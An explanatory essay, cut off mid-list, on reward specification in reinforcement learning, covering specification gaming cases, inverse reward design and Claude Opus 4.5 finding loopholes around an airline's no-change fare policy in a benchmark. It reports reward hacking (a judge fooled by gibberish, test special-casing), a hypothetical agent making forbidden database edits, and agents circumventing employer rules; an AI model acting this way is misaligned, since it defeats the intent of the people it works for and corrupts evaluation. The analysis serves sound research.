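# Reward specification when a model's good outcomes come from unintended means

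## How rewards train a model, and when a good result is unintended

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text. Reward specification is the work of deciding what earns a high score. The familiar failure is a score that rewards something nobody wanted. A different problem arises when a model gets the result the developers wanted by means they did not want. For example, a model may reach the right answer through a bad argument, or an agent may complete a customer's request by breaking a rule. The developers then have to decide whether to reward that success in full, in part or not at all.

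The policy is the trained model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model writes its response in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. A process reward depends on the steps the model took to reach that result. When no simple check exists, developers use a reward model, a second model that they train or prompt to score the first one's responses. A reward model can supply either kind of reward, because it can grade the final answer alone or every step.

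### One update in numbers

Suppose the prompt is "A shirt costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" The correct answer is $50. The training program samples five responses from the policy and gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two are right, so the mean reward is 0.4. Subtracting the mean from a response's reward gives its advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than the average response to the same prompt.

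| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale price is 80% of the original, so divide 40 by 0.8 | 50 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Twenty percent off means ten dollars off, so add 10 | 50 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Add 20% of 40 back on (three responses alike) | 48 | 0 | −0.4 each |

The program now changes the model's weights. For each token in a response, it calculates how to change the weights to make that token more probable at that position, then changes them that way in proportion to the advantage. The tokens become more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

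A simplified example, in which the policy makes a single choice among three routes, shows the size of the effect. Before the update, the policy divides 20 percent of the time, adds ten dollars 20 percent of the time and adds a fifth back 60 percent of the time. A model of this kind keeps a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. With a step size of 1, averaged over the five responses, each route's score changes by a fifth of the total advantage of the responses that used it. The change is +0.12 for dividing, +0.12 for adding ten dollars and −0.24 for adding a fifth back. The new probabilities are 24.4 percent for dividing, 24.4 percent for adding ten dollars and 51.1 percent for adding a fifth back.

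The model has become better at the problem. But the reward was for the answer, so the update also strengthened the reasoning that led to it. The rule that twenty percent means ten dollars, which is false for nearly every other price, was strengthened exactly as much as the sound method.

Real training uses the same arithmetic. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) starts from this formula, reward minus group mean. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented the group-based method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn the +0.6 and −0.4 above into about +1.22 and −0.82. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question and gave every token in a response the same advantage. Typical outcome-based training still assigns advantages this way, according to *SAEPO* (November 2026), which proposes dividing the signal more finely.

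A single number can be the reward for a very long text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that DeepSeek's R1 model averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on a set of competition mathematics problems, and cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was harsher on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, comparing the method to "sucking supervision through a straw". He pointed out that a model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the solution, and that the update then makes all of them more likely too.

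Chance also affects rewards that depend on real events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) applies the same subtraction to forecasts, which receive a reward only once the outcome is known, and the update again covers every token of the reasoning. A careless forecast that happened to come true can therefore earn a higher reward than a careful one in the same group.

Process rewards are the obvious remedy. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a reward model scores each step, the program normalises the scores, and each token receives the sum of the scores from its own step onward. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.8, the tokens in those steps receive +0.3, −0.2 and +0.8 respectively. Training now discourages the bad middle step even if the final answer is right, but only mildly, because the good last step's score is added to its own. In DeepSeek's experiments with a small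 model, step-by-step scoring beat outcome scoring on two mathematics benchmarks.

However, step scores can measure progress toward the correct answer rather than the soundness of the reasoning. *GRPO-VPS* adds to the outcome advantage a term for how much each segment of reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. A segment in which the model simply remembered the answer should score very well on this measure. A judge of soundness is hard to build. As Karpathy said, checking an answer against a key is trivial, but there is no obvious automatic way to give partial credit to a partial solution.

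### Two senses of credit

Giving a response credit can mean judging that the particular response was done well and that the model (or its maker) deserves the marks. It can also mean updating the model to make it more likely to do the same thing in the future, both on this problem and on similar ones.

Whether an update makes a response more likely depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If all five responses to the shirt problem had been correct and soundly argued, each would have earned a reward of 1, the mean would have been 1, and every advantage would have been zero, so the update would not have made any of them more or less likely. With graded scores, a poor response can become more likely, as when it earns 0.3 out of 1 in a group averaging 0.1.

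Researchers who work on training use "credit" in a technical sense that concerns the model's update. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines *credit assignment* as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for the rewards observed. Zhang defines a causal version through an experiment that restores the situation just before a given step, replaces that step with a stated alternative, lets the rest run under the same conditions, and compares the average rewards. The result depends on the alternative and on how the model continues afterwards, so a step has no single amount of credit in this sense. A step can also receive a lot of credit without deserving praise, as the false ten-dollar rule did in the shirt problem by contributing a great deal to the correct answer.

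### What a reward reinforces

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), is the best-known statement of the second view of credit. In his account, rewards "reinforce computations which lead to it", and it's an open question whether any of those computations are about reward. He considers the common description of a trained model as trying to get reward a mistake about the mechanism.

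Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that the shop is nearby, that an evening with friends will be fun, that a slice within reach should go to the mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened instead. Likewise, a robot rewarded for putting trash in a can will mostly strengthen whatever in its network recognises trash and picks it up. Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a schedule of reinforcement, asking how each reward will change the model, rather than as a statement of how good an outcome is.

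The shirt example supports part of this, since the update strengthens whatever written reasoning preceded the reward. Turner's claim also covers computations inside the network that may never appear in the text, and the arithmetic provides less support for that part. He retreated somewhat in November 2022, adding a note that reward does not in general reinforce the computations that came before it and rewording the essay to describe reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations. He also largely left language models out of the essay, writing that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when a model has learned from text before reinforcement learning begins.

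Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. He argued that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner's essay answers arguments from selection by pointing out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects if the goal is the only red object in every training episode. Christiano replied to a similar point that this requires reward and task completion to line up perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

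A lot depends on how often training contains cases where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing reward lead to different behavior. For example, when a coding exercise has a faulty test, a policy aimed at correct code fails it, while a policy aimed at passing tests writes special-case code to pass. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) agrees with Christiano about the direction of the pressure, since the motivations the developer intended are not the ones that earn the most when the reward has flaws. But it also notes that current models are far from earning the maximum reward, and that many probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have earned more, because they never happened to try them. An update can only strengthen behavior the model has produced. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong account of where long and varied training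 leads, but a weaker description of any particular model today.

### Four kinds of unintended means

A route to a good result can be unintended because the designer never thought of it. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move that astonished professional players and went on to win the game. The only objection to such a route is that nobody has checked it, and refusing to reward it discourages the model from finding new solutions. Karpathy named finding "solutions that a human might never come up with" as one advantage of reinforcement learning over training on human examples.

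The case is different when the designer has prohibited the method. For example, a support agent might correct a customer's account by editing the live database, despite instructions never to touch it. An outcome reward based only on whether the account is correct will make the agent more likely to repeat the forbidden edit, and perhaps more willing to disregard instructions in general.

A model can reach a correct answer by luck or recall. The ten-dollar rule works by luck. A model relies on recall when it remembers the answer to a published contest problem and writes it beneath a derivation that doesn't lead there. It takes several results to distinguish either from competence. If the shirt costs $80 after the same discount, for example, the ten-dollar rule gives an original price of $90, but the correct answer is $100. With enough varied problems, an outcome reward will begin to separate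 the sound method from the lucky one. Researchers have stated this tendency precisely in a proof about correct and incorrect reasoning.

Finally, the model may have been pursuing something else. For example, a model that aims to pass the tests may write correct code because, in that instance, correct code is the surest way to pass. This case is the hardest of the four to detect because the response itself may contain no fault. *The behavioral selection model* lists several different motivations that could all earn top reward in training, including a drive for reward itself, a long-term goal that the model serves by scoring well for now, and a collection of narrow habits. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that this matters to developers because near-identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment".

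These kinds overlap. The agent that edited the database may also have made a change that nobody had foreseen and that turned out well by luck.

### Where reward hacking begins

In all four kinds, the designer got the result they wanted. Reward hacking, in the narrow sense, is getting a high score without delivering that result. Karpathy gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A team was training a model on mathematics, with a language model as judge, when the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and happened to get full marks.

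*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

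Whether the agent succeeded then depends on what the true reward includes. If the company wants, among other things, an untouched database, the support agent failed and the episode was a hack. If the company cared only about correct accounts, and forbade direct edits because it believed they usually cause errors, the agent succeeded by forbidden means. Designers often don't know which of these they meant. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions commonly mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how best to get it.

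Many authors use the term more widely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, defines it as pursuing a strategy that earns a high score but that the developers neither expected nor wanted. This definition depends on the strategy used and could cover several of the cases above. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two phenomena that share the name. In the first, training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward, such as flattery that a reward model happened to favour. The second, which the post calls task gaming, is cheating on a task given to the model in words. For example, a model asked for a haiku that graders would score on syllables and nature words produces "Tree tree tree tree tree".

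The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that a model can game tasks even when its training reward was not flawed. For instance, training may rightly reward persistence, which then carries over into cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, follows common usage and calls any cheating on its tasks reward hacking. But in a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the post, METR adds that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes their cheating there as evidence of what earned reward in training, which the post considers one plausible explanation among several.

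## AlphaGo's surprising move and the flipped toy brick

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, places two unexpected solutions at opposite ends of a scale from good to bad. Move 37, the Go move that astonished professional players in 2016, is at the good end. A simulated robot arm that was meant to stack one toy brick on another, but turned the brick upside down instead, is at the bad end. Krakovna and colleagues attribute both results to the same ability to find new ways to satisfy a stated objective.

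### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it on games between human experts and then had it play against versions of itself. In the second game it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from a young age to play that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of the developers, remembered players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes his account.

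Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one. Lee said of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

People could welcome the move because the rules of Go determine who wins. The move was legal, the developers wanted AlphaGo to win, and it won. The move broke with custom, but nobody had required AlphaGo to follow it.

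### The brick

The brick comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and press it onto a second one. The obvious reward, 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, taught the arm nothing from ordinary starting positions, because random movements almost never stack the bricks. So the researchers added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least three centimetres above the table. They wrote that this height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

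At one stage of the design, however, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues say that point was the bottom face. If the arm tips the brick over, the bottom face ends up on top, and the program gives the height reward without any lifting.

The objection here is simply that the bricks were not stacked. The designers had rewarded a step toward the goal, and the arm produced the measured sign of that step without performing it. Another trial reward failed similarly. The arm held the brick but never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

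The plain reward for stacked bricks worked once the researchers started practice episodes partway through a successful attempt, so that the arm sometimes reached the goal. The arm then learned the whole task within a million time steps. So the error was in the reward for an intermediate step, which the designers had added because they thought they knew how the arm would have to do the task.

### A scale without a measuring rod

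Krakovna and colleagues' scale runs from incorrect to correct specifications, where a specification includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. Ingenuity produces a discovery if the specification is correct and a result like the flipped brick if it is incorrect. But they concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

Placing a solution on the scale is difficult because it requires already knowing what a correct specification would contain. For the brick, Krakovna and colleagues can say that the top face must be above the bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. Those conditions are easy to write down after seeing the flip. Whether the flip counts as a success also depends on the researcher's purpose. It can if they only want to know how well an algorithm maximises a given score,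 but not if they want stacked bricks.

They add that the problem gets worse as algorithms become more capable. A weak algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits a small error in the reward, so it may end up closer to what the designer wanted than a strong one would.

### The case for crediting methods nobody foresaw

Suppose AlphaGo's developers had rewarded only moves that strong players already recognised as good. A program that copied human habits perfectly would play Move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions. If it began to play the move more often, training would push it back towards that rate, no matter how many games the move won. Rewarding only the methods developers foresee can improve a model's use of those methods, but it can't lead the model to a better method.

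DeepMind ran something close to this comparison with AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move, the program searched through 1,600 simulated continuations. Training then adjusted its network to favour the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) also describes a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

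After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human data and hand-built features. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". During training, it rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

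*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* examined seven decades of professional Go. It found that players' decisions probably improved after superhuman Go programs appeared, and that the improvement coincided with moves never before seen in the record.

This is strong evidence, but it comes from a game in which the reward and the goal are the same. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, and each game tested its play against what its developers wanted. The simulated arm could also practice easily, but with the faulty height reward, more practice would only have made it better at flipping the brick.

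### A discovery and an exploit

Most tasks fall somewhere between Go and the brick. Two stories from *AI Finds A Way* show that a discovery and an exploit can look alike at first.

In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. In three-dimensional entanglement, the two photons in a pair always turn out the same color, which can be red, green or blue. The program randomly combined virtual lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory parts, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported the states with the right kind of entanglement. It also saved each useful arrangement to use as a part in later designs.

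Krenn allowed the program two crystals, each able to produce one such pair. Each pair had three possibilities, giving nine combinations, so he thought nine dimensions was the absolute limit. A week later he found that the program had produced ten dimensions.

Krenn worked out why after several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, with the two possibilities in superposition. The paths were arranged so that the photons appeared to have passed through both crystals, whichever one produced them. Their origin thus became another property that could be entangled. Krenn did not know that the physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement.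 The idea led Krenn's group to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and several laboratories have since observed effects that the theory predicted.

The exploit took place in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. To help it explore, they added rewards from a model trained on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game. Earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle at all, but this agent succeeded 40 percent of the time.

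When the researchers examined the agent's games, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the player's character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees every monster change into a different one at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it as the Oracle.

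Both results were better than the researchers had thought likely, and in both cases they had to reconstruct the method to find out whether the result was valid, because the score didn't show this. As Dharna and colleagues put it, optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". A stricter check would have caught the false Oracle, but strict checks can also reject real discoveries, as Krenn's program would have done if he had written his limit of nine into it to screen out errors.

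### What did the designer intend?

The NetHack agent failed at its task, and Krenn was happy with what his program found. A third story from the collection is a harder case because the method worked but the experts rejected it.

DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team stopped the controller from using those coils and retrained it successfully.

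Nobody had told the controller to leave the coils alone, because no engineer would have thought of using them that way. We therefore can't determine from the designers' thoughts at the time whether they intended to rule it out. The written reward is a poor guide to their intent too, because it counted the flipped brick as a success. A more promising answer is that they intended whatever they would have said if shown the method, which gives the right verdict on both the coils and the brick.

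A designer's verdict on a strange method also depends on when the designer gives it. Some Go professionals would have called Move 37 a blunder in the minute after AlphaGo played it, and Krenn would have said that a ten-dimensional state was impossible. The verdict is worth much more once the designer understands how the method works and what follows from it.

In the tokamak case, one could count the wear on the machine as part of the result. An outcome reward, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls "consequentialist", can still penalise the use of the coils if the outcome includes the machine's condition. Some objections to means are really objections to results that nobody thought to list. The paper also treats the designer's true reward as a random variable, because the agent has no access to it, and uses a proxy in its place.

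### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence of the true reward, which is what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. The probability of the written reward given the true one is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

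Suppose Alice is programming a robot to cross a yard. The dirt path takes four steps and the lawn takes two. The robot loses 1 point for each step and, if Alice minds it walking on the grass, another 4 for crossing the lawn. She can write "avoid grass", which sends the robot along the path, or "ignore grass", which sends it over the lawn, and she chooses "avoid grass".

If she minds the grass, the path is worth −4 to her and the lawn −6. With β set to 1, she would write "avoid grass" with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 88 percent. If she doesn't mind it, the lawn is worth −2 and the probability falls to 12 percent. The robot can therefore be fairly confident that she minds.

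Now the robot comes to a red square in a new yard. Crossing it takes three steps, and going around it takes six, all on dirt. Alice's reward gives red squares no value because she never thought of them. The robot assigns equal probability to a red square being worth +10 or −10 to her.

| What Alice may want | Chance she writes "avoid grass" | Probability given that she did | Value of crossing | Value of going round |
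|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass, likes red squares | 88% | 44% | +7 | −6 |
| Minds grass, dislikes red squares | 88% | 44% | −13 | −6 |
| Fine with grass, likes red squares | 12% | 6% | +7 | −6 |
| Fine with grass, dislikes red squares | 12% | 6% | −13 | −6 |

The robot can learn a lot about grass from the reward Alice wrote, but nothing about red squares, because the yard she had in mind had none. A robot that takes her reward literally drives straight across, since that route scores −3 and going round scores −6. A robot that averages over the possibilities does the same, because the straight route's possible scores of +7 and −13 average to −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes round.

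In the experiments, the unfamiliar terrain was lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot could recognise each type of terrain directly, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Every method did much worse when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

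In another experiment, which resembles the brick case, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about some squares in the test. A reward based on either sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot treated both rewards as plausible and headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, in every case the arm's designers had pictured, the brick's bottom face was high exactly when the brick had been lifted. A cautious robot that accounted for this would lift the brick, because lifting it satisfies both interpretations of the reward.

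But the arm could flip the brick in the training simulation itself, and in that case the inference can go badly wrong. In one version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, the robot works out what the written reward would make it do in training, then treats that behaviour as an expert demonstration. The faulty height reward would make it flip the brick, so the robot would conclude that its designers probably wanted the brick upside down. To avoid this, it would have to reason from the training environment as the designers imagined it, which requires knowing what they had failed to consider.

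The 2017 paper acknowledges that its model of designers' mistakes is simple. Its method also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, instead requires only that the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards. It still assumes that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training.

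Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their cautious robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones, even "a giant pot of gold". If Alice would have loved the red square, the robot in the example gave up 7 points and took −6. The researchers expected to fix this by having the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

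## An airline service agent that found a way round the fare rules

A robot built on inverse reward design has to infer its designer's wishes from an incomplete reward. A customer-service agent has more guidance, because its employer gives it written rules, but those are incomplete too. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that in a simulation its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had found two ways to change tickets that the airline's policy treated as unchangeable. The grader was set up to count refusal as the correct response, so it marked the changed tickets as failures.

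### A simulated customer, a written policy and a database

The simulation is part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) described the basic design in the first version, *τ-bench*. One language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they will settle for. The model under test plays the agent, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the airline's records. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.

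A program then calculates an outcome reward by multiplying the results of two checks, each 0 or 1. The first checks whether the final database matches the expected one. The second checks whether the agent's messages include the figures the customer needed, if any. One wrong record therefore brings the reward to 0, however well the rest of the conversation went.

The airline part has 50 tasks, set among 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The booking software enforces some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the rest, such as the rules on how many bags to charge for.

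Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to guarantee this by running each task with a GPT-4 agent and rewriting the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. They also conceded that a reward of 1 might not establish success. An agent could process a return without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires, and the final database would be the same as if it had asked.

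*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised the airline tasks and added a phone-support setting in which the customer also has tools. The agent's general instructions are to "be helpful and always follow the policy". Reviewers read 100 airline conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47, including 13 in which the error made the task impossible to complete.

### Cancel and rebook, or upgrade and change

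The airline's policy prohibits flight changes on basic economy, its cheapest class of ticket. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes two ways around this rule.

In the first route, Opus cancelled the customer's booking and made a new one for the dates they wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The second route combined two permissions. Customers could change cabin even on a basic economy ticket, and they could change flights on any other kind of ticket. So Opus upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, then changed the flight, and could move them back down afterwards.

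Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the post that launched the model, reproduces some of its reasoning about a customer who wanted to fly two days later. The reasoning starts with the ban on modifying basic economy flights, which it treats as clear, and then cites the policy's statement that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The customer wanted different flights, not a different cabin, so Opus split the request into two steps, changing the cabin first and then the flights. This would cost the customer more, but the reasoning calls it a "legitimate path within the policy".

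Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several saved versions. Anthropic thought empathy caused the behaviour. When one simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, Opus wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking".

The first route, cancelling and rebooking, may not be a loophole. Yao and colleagues used it as their opening illustration of what a good agent should do. In their example, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket she bought 21 hours earlier so that she can fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket but can cancel it and book another, because she is within 24 hours of booking. After 24 hours, the policy in the example would no longer let her cancel. The first route is therefore legitimate if the customer has a right to cancel, and breaks the cancellation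 rule if she doesn't. The system card doesn't say whether the customers Opus helped had that right.

### What the corrected score includes

Anthropic also made its own corrected version of the airline tasks and sent the fixes to the benchmark's authors. It published scores for three of its models.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
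| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Anthropic's corrections dealt with several faults in the task set-up and grading, and the loopholes were only one of them, so the 17.7 points Opus 4.5 gained shouldn't all be attributed to its finding loopholes. The older Opus 4.1 gained nearly as much.

Anthropic says its corrected version handles the loopholes, which could mean accepting the agent's solution or rewriting the policy to rule it out. If Anthropic rewrote the policy, Opus may have scored higher because it refused to change the tickets, so the higher score doesn't show that the corrected grader accepts the changes. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 look equally good on the original tasks but are 10 points apart on the corrected ones.

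### Letter and spirit

In its launch post, Anthropic calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The company says the benchmark counted it as a failure only because nobody had anticipated this way of helping, and presents the episode as an example of the "creative problem solving" that customers had praised. But it adds that finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

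The system card is less approving than the launch post. It credits the model with close reading and helpfulness, but says the second route leads to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and describes a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. The documents differ partly because the launch post covers only the upgrade, which the customer pays for, while the system card also covers cancelling and rebooking, and the possible downgrade at the end.

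Anthropic then tried a more explicit policy, which stated that the intent was to prevent any path to modification, not just direct modification. The behaviour disappeared. This eases one concern, that the model would help a sympathetic customer whatever the airline wanted.

The fact that the model stopped under the new wording is weaker evidence that it cares about the spirit of a rule. The new wording explained the rule's purpose but also prohibited every route outright, so a model that followed only the letter would have stopped too. One could separate the two effects by explaining the purpose without extending the ban, for instance by telling the agent that these tickets are cheap because their holders give up the right to change plans. If the agent then refused to upgrade and rebook, it would be reasoning from the purpose. Anthropic advises businesses to write precise policies, particularly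 when they want to prevent an outcome and not just a method.

### The customer's case and the airline's

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sided with the customer in *Claude Opus 4.5*, calling the agent's workaround "aligned behavior". He compared it to munchkining, a gamers' word for taking every advantage the rules allow. He would expect a human representative to do the same if they realised it was possible, or at least to agree if the customer knew to ask, and he said human staff had done these things for him.

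Mowshowitz does think the agent should comply if the airline has told it to obey the spirit of its rules, or not to suggest anything that goes against that spirit. Without such an instruction, he puts the burden on the airline: "If you don't like it? Fix the rule." The airline is well placed to do that, because it wrote the policy and can see every booking in its records, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that a sentence or two would be enough.

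The airline's case is that it charges less for basic economy because those customers accept that they can't change their plans. Suppose a basic economy seat costs $100 and an economy seat on the same flight $160. If Opus upgrades a customer for $60 and then moves them to another flight, the customer has paid for a flexible ticket and used its flexibility. The airline has lost little, except perhaps the chance to sell them a new ticket. But if Opus then moves them back to basic economy and the airline refunds the $60, the customer has changed a ticket that doesn't allow changes, without paying extra. Any customer could do the same, so nobody would have a reason to pay for flexibility.

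The wording also gives the airline some support. The sentence that permits cabin changes ends with "without changing the flights", which suggests that whoever wrote it wanted to allow a better seat and nothing more. The agent works for the airline, and it would stretch the rule for everyone who asked, not just for a few customers a day as a human clerk might. A restriction could therefore disappear before anyone at the company had decided to drop it. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who pointed out how many such loopholes there must be in American law.

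Other models might have sided with the airline. Mowshowitz reports that when asked about the case, Opus called it a tough decision but leaned toward helping the customer. Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 preferred the airline's reading, with Grok the least confident and Gemini the most. A model's opinion of a case only roughly predicts what it would do in one, but if an airline relied on its agent to fill the gaps in its policy, the policy could change whenever the airline switched models.

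The upgrade alone seems defensible, since the customer pays for a ticket that permits the change. Downgrading afterwards does not seem defensible, because its only purpose is to recover the money that made the change legitimate. An agent in doubt could also transfer the customer to a human colleague, which is the closest thing in this setting to asking the designer. A transfer leaves the bookings unchanged, so it would probably have passed the grader too.

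Anthropic was testing the model, not training it. But suppose a developer used the original grader as a training reward, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an upgrade, and in five attempts at one of these tasks the agent refused three times and upgraded the customer twice. The mean reward is 0.6, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.4 and each upgrade −0.6. Training would discourage the upgrade along with everything that led to it, including the careful reading of the policy and the effort to find something the customer was allowed to do. If the reward were instead for giving customers what they asked for, the upgrades would get +0.6 and the refusals −0.4, and training would encourage the agent to look for ways around rules. If the grader accepted both outcomes, every attempt would get the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the agent would learn nothing from them.

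A better grader could check the fare in the final database state. The fare is different for a customer who upgraded to economy and stayed there than for one who then downgraded, so the grader could accept the first and reject the second. However, the designers would have to think of this check beforehand, and the original grader failed these attempts because its designers had thought of only one acceptable ending.

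### Successes that break the rules

The opposite error, passing an agent that broke the rules, seems to be more common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, use the term "corrupt success" for cases where the agent leaves the database in the right state but violates the policy or misinforms the customer. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 through τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each, and examined the conversations as well as the results.

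Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, scores an agent on four axes. *Utility* is the benchmark's own verdict on whether the agent completed the task. *Efficiency* covers time, length, the number of tool calls and whether any of them were redundant. *Interaction quality* concerns the customer's experience, such as whether the agent respected their stated wishes and answered their questions. *Procedural integrity* has four parts:

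- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
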